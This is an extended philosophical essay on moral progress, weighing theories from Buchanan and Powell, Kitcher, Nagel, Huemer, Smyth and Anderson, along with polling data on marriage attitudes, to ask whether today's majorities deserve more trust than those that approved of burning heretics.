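The heresy case therefore does little to settle most moral disputes. Someone who thinks prison sentences are too long may remind the majority that majorities once burned heretics, but someone who thinks sentences are too short can say the same. The reminder gives both of them a reason to listen, but it is not evidence that either is right. It begins to favour one side only when someone shows that a particular opinion resembles the old ones in whatever made them wrong.

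The argument also applies to the critic's own moral beliefs. A dissenter grew up in the same society as her neighbours and has the same faculties, so if their opinions are doubtful, hers probably are too. Dissenters as a group can look wiser in hindsight than they were, because people remember Castellio and forget the many who were wrong.

On yes-or-no questions, the minority is right only when the majority is wrong. If a town's majority is wrong about five of 50 moral questions, someone who opposes it on all 50 is wrong about 45. The record of past majorities would favour dissent as such only if they had been wrong more than half the time, and neither Williams's arguments nor the history of heresy laws shows that. A dissenter who wants people to prefer her opinion to the majority's needs an argument about the question itself, as Castellio and Bayle had about punishing heretics.

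## What moral progress is and what counts as evidence of it

People who reject step 4, the claim that we are not relevantly different from the majorities who approved of burning heretics, usually appeal to moral progress. They think people understand morality better now than in 1553. To judge that reply, we need to know what would count as better understanding and how we could distinguish it from a mere change of opinion.

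### Better beliefs and better conduct

Suppose the magistrates of the imaginary town stop flogging blasphemers. The townspeople may have come to think flogging is wrong. Or they may still approve of it, and the magistrates stopped only because merchants of another faith refused to trade with the town, or because the only man willing to use the whip died. The flogging ends in all three cases, but only in the first has anyone learned something about morality.

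*Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, distinguishes "narrow" moral progress, which is change in people's moral attitudes, from "wide" moral progress, which also includes gains such as lower child mortality. A country is better off when fewer children die, but its majority may be no wiser about prisons, so the reply to step 4 requires narrow progress.

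The philosophers Buchanan and Powell similarly argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that moral progress in the robust sense has to come about through people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and sympathy, or improve them. Their test case is the murder rate in Europe, which has fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. If stronger states and growing markets caused the early decline, as some scholars think, people killed less because they feared punishment or wanted customers. In another example, the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship in 212 to all free men in Roman territory, but he may only have wanted more taxpayers and soldiers.

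Better conduct can lead to better beliefs. Buchanan and Powell think this happened with murder, because most people now refrain from killing strangers partly for moral reasons. Beliefs can also improve before conduct does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people widely believed the slave trade and Chinese footbinding were wrong long before those practices ended, and that a sense of honour and collective shame finally moved them to act.

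A moral improvement that happens by luck doesn't count as progress. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) compare it to an architect who changes a design at random and happens to get a better house. If a majority reached the right view of heresy by luck, that would be no reason to trust it about anything else.

### Jamieson's naive conception

The philosopher Dale Jamieson calls the simplest definition of moral progress the "naive conception". Under this definition, moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common, whatever the cause. This definition works well for someone who judges everything by a single principle, such as total well-being.

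The naive conception is much harder to apply when values conflict. When the town stops flogging blasphemers, the man who curses God gains freedom, but his devout neighbours have to listen to him insult what they love most. People who care more about liberty than reverence will say the town has improved, and people with the opposite priorities will say it has got worse. They can't use the naive conception to settle who is right, because to apply it they must already know which state of affairs is better.

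Even so, Jamieson (2009) answers the question in his title, *Is There Progress in Morality?*, with a qualified yes. He starts from clear cases instead of a principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks any plausible measure of progress must count the abolition of slavery, the reduction of poverty and the extension of liberty, among other changes. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on well-being, can agree with these examples, and so can people who think of morality in terms of duties or virtues.

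Buchanan and Powell also start from examples, including greater freedom from religious persecution. This is a sensible way to work out what "moral progress" means, but the examples can't also serve as evidence that the persecutors were wrong, since anyone who counts religious freedom as progress has already decided that they were. That evidence has to come from arguments like those of Castellio and Bayle.

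### Ceasing to condemn what is not wrong

Buchanan and Powell sort moral progress into ten types. The end of blasphemy laws fits best under "proper demoralization", in which people rightly come to accept behaviour they used to condemn. Their examples include lending money at interest, premarital sex and interracial marriage. In a separate article, *De-moralization as emancipation*, Buchanan and Powell (2017) describe the old prohibitions as "surplus moral constraints", which limit people's liberty without a valid moral reason.

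A society can err by condemning too much, so ceasing to condemn something can be moral progress. This type is easy to overlook because people often think of moral progress as discovering new wrongs. If most people stopped minding theft, that would be demoralization too, but not the proper kind, and nobody can tell the proper kind from the improper kind without first working out whether the act is wrong.

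The end of blasphemy laws also involves more than one kind of change. A devout woman in the town might still think that cursing God is a terrible sin but now believe that nobody should be flogged for it. She has come to condemn a punishment she once accepted, which Buchanan and Powell call "proper moralization", but she hasn't demoralized blasphemy. Her neighbour, who has lost his faith, no longer minds the curse, but he might still be willing to flog someone for insulting the king.

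Both would tell a pollster that they oppose flogging blasphemers, but only the woman has become more tolerant of speech she hates. The growth in American tolerance for opponents of religion may include both kinds of change.

Two of Buchanan and Powell's other types are also relevant. One is better moral reasoning, such as applying principles more consistently, as Bayle did when he asked what would happen if every church followed the same command. The other is a better understanding of what morality is. Buchanan and Powell think many people now recognise that "God commands it" is not reason enough, and that moral rules need a justification people from other cultures could follow. But this contrast with the past is easy to exaggerate. Aquinas did more than cite a command when he compared heretics to forgers, and people of any religion can assess that comparison.

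### Discovering truths or solving problems

Many moral realists think of moral progress as discovery. On this view, burning heretics was always wrong, even when hardly anyone noticed, just as Neptune existed before astronomers found it. The utilitarian Peter Singer, who holds a view of this kind, thinks that reasoning allows people to set aside their bias towards their own group and see that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration.

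The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a different account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He regards morality as a social technology that our ancestors developed to live together. Small groups of early humans ran into trouble whenever members ignored one another's interests or desires. Kitcher calls these lapses "altruism failures". Rules helped because a person who felt no sympathy for a neighbour could still follow a rule that took the neighbour's wishes into account. Moral progress consists in solving problems of this kind, and each solution can reveal new ones. Kitcher calls this "progress from" as opposed to "progress to". A bicycle maker makes progress of the first kind by fixing the faults in last year's model without knowing what a perfect bicycle would be like.

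On Kitcher's account, religious toleration was an improvement because it helped people of different faiths share a city. But Aquinas thought heresy was the problem and execution was part of the solution. If solving problems were all that mattered, a crusade that wiped out heresy in a region might count as progress.

Kitcher can answer that burning a man ignores his interests and desires about as completely as anyone can. This is a good reply to Aquinas, who did not defend burning heretics as a way to help them. Augustine is harder to answer, because he thought he was serving the Donatists' real interests against their present desires. To show he was mistaken, Kitcher would have to say what their real interests were, and a realist will suspect that this is a moral truth to be discovered.

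The two accounts also differ about what a majority's approval could be evidence of. If moral progress is discovery, the approval of the nine hundred is evidence that flogging is right. If it is problem-solving, their approval is evidence of how well the arrangement works, and weak evidence even of that, because they never curse God and so are never flogged.

A person can believe in moral truths and still be reluctant to measure progress by a fixed list of them. Buchanan and Powell recommend this caution because people are so fallible about what morality demands. An inquisitor's list, for example, would have put defending the faith near the top.

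### Nagel on reasons people could not yet see

Thomas Nagel's 2023 account of moral progress, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combines discovery with historical development. He thinks some moral progress, such as the end of slavery and the end of the suppression of homosexuality, is the discovery of reasons that had existed all along. In his view, people in any period could work out that pain is bad and that if they have reason to object to certain treatment, others have the same reason.

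Nagel puts freedom of religion and freedom of expression in another category. The case for them depends on modern ideas about what makes a government legitimate and how far individuals should be independent of the state. He argues that people in feudal societies could not have grasped these ideas, however well they reasoned.

This seems to threaten step 2, that the majorities who approved of punishing heretics were wrong. If the reasons for religious freedom existed but feudal people couldn't recognise them, those people were still wrong, though perhaps not to blame, like a medieval doctor who bled a patient to cure a fever. Step 2 still holds on that reading, and step 4 becomes more worrying, because there may be reasons that we can't recognise either. But if the reasons came into existence only with modern states and modern ideas, feudal majorities weren't wrong, and step 2 would be false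 of them, though it could still be true of a majority that favours such punishments today.

Nagel's view may excuse medieval people for failing to protect free speech, but it does much less to excuse the executions. The right to publish an attack on the Trinity may well rest on modern political ideas, but the objection to burning a man alive for a sincere belief needs only the kinds of reasoning that Nagel thinks are open to everyone. David Joris had no theory of the liberal state when he pleaded for Servetus, and Augustine had none while he still opposed all coercion of the Donatists.

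### Polls on marriage

Opinion polls record some of the changes that Buchanan and Powell count as proper demoralization. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, when Gallup first asked. Approval was still only 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. It first reached a majority in 1997, at 64%, and was 94% by 2021.

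In 1968, Gallup found that 56% of non-white adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white adults, so the majority view depended on which group was counted. If most Americans were wrong about interracial marriage then, a majority of the people whom segregation had harmed most were right.

Approval rose partly because a great many people changed their minds, or at least their answers, and not only because younger people replaced older ones. In 1991, approval was 64% among adults under 30, 56% among those aged 30 to 49, and 27% among those 50 and over. By 2021, 91% of people aged 50 and over approved, and nearly all of them had already been adults in 1991. Even if 64% of them had approved in 1991, like the under-30s, their approval would still have risen by 27 points. Deaths could explain that rise only if people who approved lived much longer than those who disapproved.

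What people approve of can differ from what they do. Axios' *Survey* (2026) reports that in research by Gallup and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, about a quarter of American adults said they had a spouse or partner of a different race or ethnicity. But Americans' social networks were more segregated than the make-up of the population would predict.

Opinion on same-sex marriage changed faster, but support has recently fallen a little. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for legal recognition rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then slipped to 65% in May 2026. The share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022 and is now 62%.

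Most of the decline is among Republicans. The table gives the percentage who support same-sex marriage, combining Gallup's recent figures with the 2004 figures in Lotz (2026), *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*.

| | 2004 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54 | 87 | 87 |
| Independents | 48 | 73 | 67 |
| Republicans | 22 | 55 | 37 |

Another large series shows a similar overall decline. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), based on interviews with more than 22,000 adults, reports support of 53% in 2015, 69% in 2022 and 65% in 2025. But PRRI found 49% support among Republicans in 2025, far above Gallup's latest figure, so the size of the Republican decline is uncertain. PRRI also found that between 2015 and 2025 support fell from 71% to 67% among adults under 30 and rose from 41% to 61% among those 65 and over.

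Gallup notes that the decline came while conservative leaders were attacking diversity programmes. If Republicans followed their leaders when support fell, some Americans may also have followed leaders when it rose.

If the earlier rise in support is evidence that same-sex marriage is right, then the fall from 71% to 65% should be some evidence that it is wrong. Few supporters would accept this, because they don't think the case for same-sex marriage got weaker after 2022. That is reasonable, but it means their confidence rests on the case itself and not on the trend.

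### Which arguments change public opinion

A change in opinion is better evidence of progress if people were persuaded by good arguments than if they merely followed their leaders. Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm and his colleagues have studied which kinds of argument predict such changes. Their theory builds on psychological research which found that liberals and conservatives both care about harm and fairness, but conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments about fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, while those about purity persuade mainly conservatives. Over time, public opinion should move towards whichever side has the better arguments about harm and fairness.

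In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021), Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues put 98 questions from the General Social Survey to 568 Americans, with about 110 people judging each question. Participants said, for example, whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. They then ticked the arguments that justified their answer, from a list that might include "someone acts unfairly" or "someone does something disgusting". They also ticked the arguments they expected an opponent to choose. Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which arguments went with which opinions, even when they disagreed about the opinions.

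An opinion's argument advantage is a score between −1 and 1 that measures how much more often people tick widely accepted arguments for it than for its opposite. If 50% tick a fairness argument for letting an atheist speak and 20% tick it for stopping him, the difference is 0.3. The researchers average these differences to get the score.

In 2019 Strimling, Vartanova and their colleagues compared scores of this kind with American opinion on 74 moral issues from 1972 to 2016. Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg’s Climate Activism Effective?* reports that opinions with a larger advantage on harm and fairness gained support faster, among both liberals and conservatives. The researchers think this explains why support for gay rights grew faster than support for abortion rights, where considerations of harm and fairness are less clear-cut. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces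 in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of 35 policies, found a correlation of 0.79 between a policy's argument advantage and its trend in public support, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Fitting past trends is easier than predicting new ones, so Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published forecasts in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* before the next General Social Survey results came out. They correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of the 60 opinions they could check, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the forecasts explained only 13% of the variation in the changes.

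Strimling and colleagues then left out 14 questions that they linked to the protests after George Floyd's murder and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. This raised the figures to 76% and 39%, but the exclusion was not part of their original plan, so the first figures are the fairer test. The forecasts did well on homosexuality and interracial marriage. On free speech for atheists, they did slightly worse than a simple prediction that nothing would change.

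The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage also goes against the theory. Strimling and colleagues accept that court rulings and politicians' statements can temporarily push opinion the other way, but they expect arguments to matter more in the long run. Their forecasts extend to 2030, so a longer decline would be strong evidence against those forecasts.

If the theory is broadly right, people respond to moral arguments, which is encouraging for anyone who believes in moral progress. But an argument advantage measures how many people accept a kind of argument, not whether the argument is sound. In a country where everyone cared about purity and only half cared about fairness, the same process would spread opinions that appealed to purity, and blasphemy laws might grow more popular. Arguments about harm also depend on what people believe about the facts, as Aquinas's argument did.

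### Huemer's inference from liberal convergence

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the overall direction of moral change is evidence of moral truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, torture, murder, rape, war, slavery, capital punishment and colonialism have all declined sharply over the past decades and centuries. These changes form a coherent shift towards liberal values, such as the equality of persons and opposition to gratuitous violence. Huemer infers that the best explanation for this shift is that those values are true. Similarly, if sailors from many ports draw increasingly similar maps of a coast, the best explanation is usually that the coast has that shape.

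But the sailors might have copied one another. Rival explanations matter because Huemer's evidence is weaker the more likely the shift would have been even if liberal values were not true. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone starts out 50% confident in those values and thinks the shift was 90% likely if they are true. If the shift was only 10% likely otherwise, that person should become 90% confident. If other causes made it 60% likely anyway, the person should become only 60% confident.

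A rival explanation is that strong countries can spread their values through conquest, trade and conditions on aid, whether or not the values are true. Power can't be the full explanation, because strong countries have also spread illiberal laws, as Britain did with the blasphemy laws that Pakistan inherited. The end of colonialism also went against the interests of powerful states.

Imitation is harder to dismiss. Sauer's *Trust the Process* mentions struggles for prestige among the causes that other writers have proposed for moral progress. If governments abolish the death penalty partly to look respectable to other governments, their decisions are not independent judgments that it is wrong. Their agreement may then be as weak as evidence as the agreement among medieval kingdoms that learned their heresy laws from a shared Church.

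Wealth may matter even more. Buchanan and Powell describe inclusive morality, which extends moral concern beyond one's own group, as a "luxury good" that is likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. It can erode if harsh conditions return. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that prosperity after industrialisation may have started the change in values they study.

A cause of this kind may still be related to the truth. People who no longer fear famine or invasion may be able to think more fairly about strangers, just as a judge thinks more clearly when nobody is threatening her. But prosperity may also make people generous because generosity then requires less sacrifice. Huemer needs the first explanation to account for much of the change, and the decline in violence alone can't show that it does.

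Some items on Huemer's list are also poor evidence about beliefs. Murder could have declined because states became better at punishing it. The abolition of slavery is a stronger example for Huemer. Buchanan and Powell accept that economic interests may have helped to end slavery, but they point out that abolitionists made moral appeals against powerful self-interested opposition. They think these appeals helped abolition succeed.

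The convergence is also incomplete, since dozens of countries still have blasphemy laws. Huemer could reply that people discover truths at different speeds. His argument gives liberal values some support, but much less than it would if countries had reached them independently and wealth had played no part.

### Measuring the past by present values

Suppose the imaginary town has a majority view on each of 100 moral questions, and each view has a one-in-ten chance of reversing in every generation, for no reason. On average, the present majority will agree with the majority of *n* generations ago on 100 × (1 + 0.8^*n*)/2 of the questions.

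The townspeople will agree with their parents' generation on 90 questions and with their grandparents' on 82. They will agree with the generation five back on about 66 and with the generation ten back on about 55, which is not much better than chance. If they treat their own views as correct, their history will look like steady progress towards the truth, even though every change was an accident.

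Modern readers who find their great-grandparents more enlightened than the crusaders may be making the same mistake. Strimling and colleagues found that projecting past trends forward was more accurate than assuming no change, so real opinion doesn't move completely at random. But a steady trend can also lead away from the truth, and people at the end of it would still think it had led them to the right views.

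Jamieson admits that his choice of clear cases may reflect the liberal culture of his time. By his measure, hierarchical societies and those that honour warriors are backward, and their members might rank his society just as low. Another reason for caution is that European thinkers of the Enlightenment ranked civilisations by how much freedom they allowed, and Europeans used such rankings to justify colonial rule.

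Nobody can judge the past without using some values, and astronomers similarly use current theories to judge old ones. But an astronomer can point to eclipses that the old tables failed to predict, and people who trusted those tables could see these failures for themselves. A believer in moral progress needs to point to a similar fault in the old moral view, one that its own supporters had reason to recognise.

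The case against burning heretics has this advantage, because Castellio and Joris relied on beliefs they shared with Calvin. Something similar may have happened with gay rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell think people helped bring about the change by noticing conflicts between their feelings and beliefs. A father who believed homosexuality was shameful might find that he couldn't feel ashamed of his gay son. That would give him a reason, by his own standards, to reconsider. But he would need more than consistency to decide whether to give up the belief or try to change the feeling.

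## Whether progress makes the present majority trustworthy

Suppose people in many countries now understand religious freedom better than the Genevans who burned Michael Servetus in 1553. Believers in moral progress can then reject step 4 of the argument from heresy and blasphemy, the claim that we are not relevantly different from the majorities that approved of such punishments.

The best case for trusting today's majorities more than those that supported heresy laws is that people now form their opinions under better conditions. A cobbler in Geneva could hardly have read what Servetus wrote against the Trinity, because the city burned both Servetus and his book. He heard Calvin's side from the pulpit and had good reason to keep quiet about any doubts. His wife had no vote on anything the city did. He may also have believed that God sent plague to towns that tolerated blasphemers. He was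 like a juror who has heard only the prosecution, and the mistakes of such jurors are poor evidence about jurors who hear both sides. Today anyone with a library card can read Aquinas, Calvin and Castellio, women vote, and doctors know that a bacterium causes plague.

This objection is serious because past failures count against us only if we share the relevant traits of the people who failed, as Roush argued about science. Censorship, exclusion and ignorance are plainly relevant. Mill would agree that an opinion deserves more confidence where people are free to contradict it.

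### Better than before and good enough to be final

A majority can be much more reliable than earlier majorities and still not be reliable enough to settle moral questions. Doctors in Vienna in the 1840s knew far more anatomy than medieval doctors did, partly because they dissected so many corpses. But they had not yet learned that they could carry infection from the corpses to their patients, so many of them went from dissections to deliver babies without disinfecting their hands, and mothers died.

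Suppose a town's majority is wrong about 40 of 100 moral questions, and each century the number of errors halves, to 20, then 10, then 5. Each of these majorities can truthfully say it is the best so far. The last is still wrong about five questions and doesn't know which ones. Williams's Romans, who were proud of having given up human sacrifice, were in this position.

The differences between Geneva and a modern democracy are also matters of degree, and they vary from question to question. A country can debate religion openly while excluding the people most affected by another policy. In the United States, for example, everyone now has a voice on heresy, but only Maine and Vermont let people vote while they are in prison for a serious crime, so most people imprisoned for such crimes have no vote to influence sentencing policy.

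### Smyth's demand for a theory of error

Anyone who rejects step 4 is claiming to know why earlier people went wrong where we went right. In *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, Nicholas Smyth calls such an explanation a theory of error. He argues that people who claim moral knowledge despite widespread disagreement must provide one, rather than just point out that the other side is mistaken. For example, if a child thinks a straight stick standing in water is bent, a theory of error would be that water makes straight sticks look bent and the child hasn't seen this often enough to allow for it.

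Smyth imagines a woman, Suzy, who sees a stick in an aquarium and believes it is bent. If someone asks why her belief is reliable, she can point to her eyesight. One dissenter among a thousand people doesn't undermine this answer, since good eyes sometimes fail. But ten thousand dissenters with normal eyesight do, because the same kind of eyes led them to the opposite belief. Suzy now has to find a difference between herself and the dissenters that makes her more likely to be right.

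A modern opponent of burning heretics has the same problem. "I consulted my conscience" is no answer, because Calvin could have said so too.

A proposed theory can fail in two ways. Smyth calls the first symmetry, meaning the explanation applies equally well to us. "They believed what their parents taught them" fails this way, since most of us did too. The second is empirical inadequacy, meaning the theory identifies a relevant difference between them and us but explains too few of the errors. "They misunderstood the words 'compel them to come in'" might be true of Augustine, but it can't explain why Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians.

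The philosopher W. D. Ross thought earlier generations lacked the "moral maturity" to grasp basic moral truths. Smyth suspects that this is just another way of saying that they had the wrong moral beliefs.

### False beliefs about hell and plague

Perhaps the persecutors shared our values but were wrong about the facts. They thought that God punished whole communities for tolerating blasphemers and that heretics led other people to hell. In a sixth-century law, the emperor Justinian blamed blasphemy for famines, earthquakes and plagues. Anyone who believed that and cared about his neighbours had reason to want blasphemers stopped.

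Smyth thinks factual mistakes explain much less moral error than philosophers suppose, because a belief can support a moral view without having caused it. Someone might say we ought to exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. But if he learned that cockroaches were harmless, he would probably still want them dead, because they disgust him. A theory of moral error has to identify the belief or feeling that explains a view, in this case disgust, rather than a belief that only rationalizes it.

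We could test whether a factual belief explains a moral view or only rationalizes it by taking away the belief and seeing whether the view survives. Nobody can do this to a medieval crowd, but some historical cases give indirect evidence. Augustine's change of mind about coercion suggests that factual beliefs did explain his view. Guibert de Nogent repeated a story that heretics burned babies and baked the ashes into bread. That story looks more like a rationalization, because people who already hated heretics would have found it easy to believe.

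Belief in damnation alone can't explain the persecutors' error, because many of their critics also believed in damnation. Castellio and Locke both thought salvation was at stake in religion but opposed killing people over it. Most Americans still tell pollsters they believe in hell, and very few want to burn anyone for heresy. If the belief contributed to persecution, it must have done so alongside other beliefs, such as confidence that the Church could tell exactly which doctrines led to hell.

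The belief that God damned heretics was also probably not purely factual. Smyth points out that people on both sides of the abortion debate agree that killing a person is wrong, but that their moral views help to determine what they count as a person. Something similar may be true of hell. Christians usually believed that God damned only those who deserved it, so the belief that he damned heretics already contained the judgment that heresy deserved a terrible punishment. That judgment is close to the error that the theory is supposed to explain.

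The belief that blasphemy brings plague is a better candidate for factual error. In 1894 the bacteriologist Alexandre Yersin identified the microbe that causes plague, so we know something that Justinian did not. People who say the persecutors were wrong about hell may be correct, but they can't point to a comparable discovery made since Aquinas. Factual error therefore explains well why people feared that a city would suffer for its blasphemers, but it explains their fear for souls much less well.

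### Interests and inconsistency

In R. I. Moore's account, princes and bishops also extended their power by hunting heretics. Smyth discusses similar theories from the philosophers Richard Boyd and David Brink, who attribute many moral errors to class interest, selfishness and organized religion. He thinks they explain much of what people used to believe, but he objects that neither philosopher shows that these forces affect us any less. The political theorist Judith Shklar traced liberalism itself to the lower and middle classes' fear of authoritarian rulers, and Smyth adds that the modern belief in equality grew out of the belief that all souls are equal before God.

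Toleration benefits us by letting businesses hire people of any faith and by helping countries with many churches avoid civil war. Castellio risked a great deal to defend it and had little to gain. But most people who reject religious executions today have never had to sacrifice anything for that view, so its popularity is not evidence that they would give up a wrong that benefited them.

Smyth argues that applying their own principles consistently would not necessarily have led the persecutors to tolerance, because people can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. Someone who would rescue a drowning child nearby but ignores a starving child abroad could start helping the distant child, or could decide that distance matters morally. Augustine similarly appealed to a moral difference when he argued that the Church's persecution of others was righteous but persecution of the Church was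 not. His position was consistent because he thought the truth of the Catholic faith justified treating the two cases differently.

The case against Calvin still stands, because Castellio and Joris relied on beliefs he shared, which gave him a reason to change his mind. But a theory of error must also explain why he didn't, and why we would have done better in his place. American slaveholders also shared the Golden Rule with their opponents and disputed only how it applied to slaves.

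A more promising theory is that the persecutors silenced the people who could have corrected them. Geneva did differ from a country with a free press in this way, and the difference affects who is likely to be right. But silencing critics explains why the error lasted, not how it began. It also doesn't adequately explain some other errors. Opponents of the slave trade could publish their views in eighteenth-century Britain, yet for decades most of the public took the trade for granted.

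### Anderson on power and protest

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, asks how we can tell that a change in moral norms was progress without assuming that our own view is correct. She proposes judging the process that produced the change. If people changed their norms through learning, we have some reason to think the new ones are better. The two ways of learning she names are reducing bias and trying out different ways of living.

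Anderson is most concerned about the bias that comes from having power over people who can't hold the powerful to account. Agnes Tam explains in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Anderson thinks such power "makes people morally blind" by making it extraordinarily hard for them to distinguish what they want from what is right. When a duty is inconvenient, powerful people bend the facts or the principle until the duty seems not to apply to them, often without noticing.

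One of Anderson's examples is the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery as a violation of human rights but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that slaves who were freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters, whose cruelty he knew about, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that he wanted equal rights for women immediately, and she takes the contrast as a sign of racial bias. Condorcet might have replied that giving women the vote carried less risk. But he was imagining the risk of immediate emancipation from a great distance, and he had not heard from the enslaved people who would have to wait for their freedom.

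Anderson's remedy is for those people to resist. Slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were happier than free workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping north, and free workers did not go south to become slaves. Every escape was evidence against what slaveholders said about their slaves. Protest also matters because powerful people can ignore an argument more easily than a boycott or a strike. Anderson compares these corrections to blinding in a drug trial, which makes the result more reliable but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

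This fits part of the history of toleration. French Protestants won limited rights of worship in the Edict of Nantes in 1598 after 36 years of civil war in which neither side could destroy the other, not by persuading Catholics that Aquinas was wrong. The crown later captured their fortresses, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict. His predecessors had evidently learned that they couldn't crush the Protestants, not that it would be wrong to do so.

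Anderson's other method, trying out ways of living, helps explain what was wrong with Augustine's evidence. Augustine's home town had also been an experiment, but the side that favoured the penalties reported the result. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson says that such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. White observers of emancipation made a similar mistake. Tam reports that when freed slaves refused to work the old hours, the observers blamed laziness, although many of the freed people had chosen to farm for themselves and spend time with their families.

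The Dutch Republic, where Bayle and Locke both lived in exile, provided a fairer test. The state did not treat all faiths equally, and Catholics had to worship in private buildings. But people of many religions lived side by side and could publish accounts of it, and the country grew rich instead of suffering the disasters Justinian would have predicted.

But protest doesn't always improve moral beliefs. The people who burned the prisoners at Soissons did so without waiting for the clergy's decision, and the Pakistanis who demanded Asia Bibi's death were defying their Supreme Court, which had acquitted her. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson accepts that social movements are not progressive in themselves. Her test is whether a movement corrects the biases of powerful people. The protesters in Pakistan may have thought they were doing that, since the judges were powerful. But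 Bibi, a Christian farm labourer, had far less power than they did. To apply the test, we have to ask who has power over whom in each dispute, and a majority can be the powerful side.

Tam raises a different problem with a central example of Anderson's, the British campaign against the slave trade, which Parliament banned in 1807. The enslaved took no equal or direct part in the campaign. White Britons founded the main society, signed most of the petitions and stopped buying sugar. Tam also argues that many Britons already knew that slavery was wrong and went along with it because of what they expected of one another. On her account, the campaigners succeeded by turning the trade into a matter of national shame.

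If Tam is right, the British needed a reason to act more than they needed better moral beliefs. Her argument also makes it harder to infer beliefs from practices, since a country can continue a practice that most of its people think is wrong. But it doesn't refute the narrower point that people's opinions are less trustworthy when they concern those who can't answer back.

### Kitcher's ideal conversation

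Philip Kitcher, who thinks of morality as a technology for living together, has a more exact standard. According to *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), he asks what would result from an ideal conversation in which everyone the decision might affect takes part, has the best available factual information, and regards the others with sympathy and as equals.

The conversation begins when someone complains about a situation. If the others would agree under the three conditions that the situation is urgent, they look for a response and try out proposals. They have finished when everyone affected would endorse one of the proposals. A change counts as progress if people would keep it no matter how long such conversations continued.

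According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher thinks the abolition of slavery and the expansion of women's opportunities could have come sooner if people had used this method. He means the method for actual people, not only philosophers. When nobody can assemble the whole group, he wants individuals to try to work out how its conversation would go.

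The nine hundred people in the imaginary town who approve of flogging the blasphemer have met none of these conditions if they have never listened to him. In a majority vote he has one vote in a thousand, but nobody has to hear his side. In Kitcher's conversation the townspeople would need his agreement to the flogging, which he is unlikely to give.

The information condition is harder to apply to heresy. If the participants knew whether heretics go to hell, they could settle much of the dispute with Aquinas at once. But nobody in Geneva knew this, and nobody knows it now. When we imagine the conversation, we are likely to give everyone our own beliefs about hell, which leads them to agree with us. In a more careful version, the participants would know only that they disagree and can't settle the matter, and their conclusion would rest mostly on Bayle's argument.

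*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* identifies another weakness in the process, which starts only when someone complains. In some societies nearly everyone, including most women, has accepted that women should not do certain things. Kitcher calls this false consciousness, and he recommends that societies periodically review such restrictions even when nobody objects. The article argues that he isn't entitled to this recommendation if, as he seems to think, the conversation itself is what makes a change progressive. Without a complaint there is no conversation, and so no wrong for a review to find. He could avoid this problem by admitting that some wrongs exist before anyone discusses them, but then the conversation would be a way of discovering moral truths, which he wanted to do without.

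Which view he takes matters little for judging majorities, because on either one, the silence of the people a practice harms is weak evidence that they accept it. An Egyptian Muslim who says nothing against the execution of apostates might agree with it, be afraid to object, or never have imagined a society without it.

### Evidence from the future

People sometimes try to settle a moral dispute by saying their opponents are on the wrong side of history. This can be just a dramatic way of calling them wrong. Adam Green (2018) argues in *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence* that it can also be a claim about higher-order evidence, which bears on how well someone has judged a question and not directly on the question itself. A pilot who learns that her cabin is short of oxygen has reason to distrust her calculations, even if she has found no mistake in them. Similarly, if we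 learned that nearly everyone who considered a question after us came to disagree with our answer, we would have reason to distrust it. Green models appeals to the judgment of history as imaginary elections, in which people's opinions count as votes on what is true.

Later opinion would be good evidence if the people who held it knew more and could speak freely. In 408, almost everyone in Augustine's home town rejected Donatism, but the emperors' edicts had helped to produce that agreement. Someone who learned in advance what the town would think might have treated it as better evidence against the Donatists than it was.

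We also can't consult future opinion. We can only guess at it, and the guess depends on what we already believe. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that her country's prison sentences are unjust. She thinks that if they are, there is an 80% chance that most people a century from now will condemn them, and that if they aren't, the chance is 30%. The overall chance of condemnation is then

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

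If she learned that most people in the future did condemn the sentences, she should become 80% confident that they are unjust (0.48 ÷ 0.60). If she learned that they did not, she should become 30% confident (0.12 ÷ 0.40). Before she learns either, the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%, which is the confidence she started with. She therefore can't become more confident by expecting most people in the future to agree with her.

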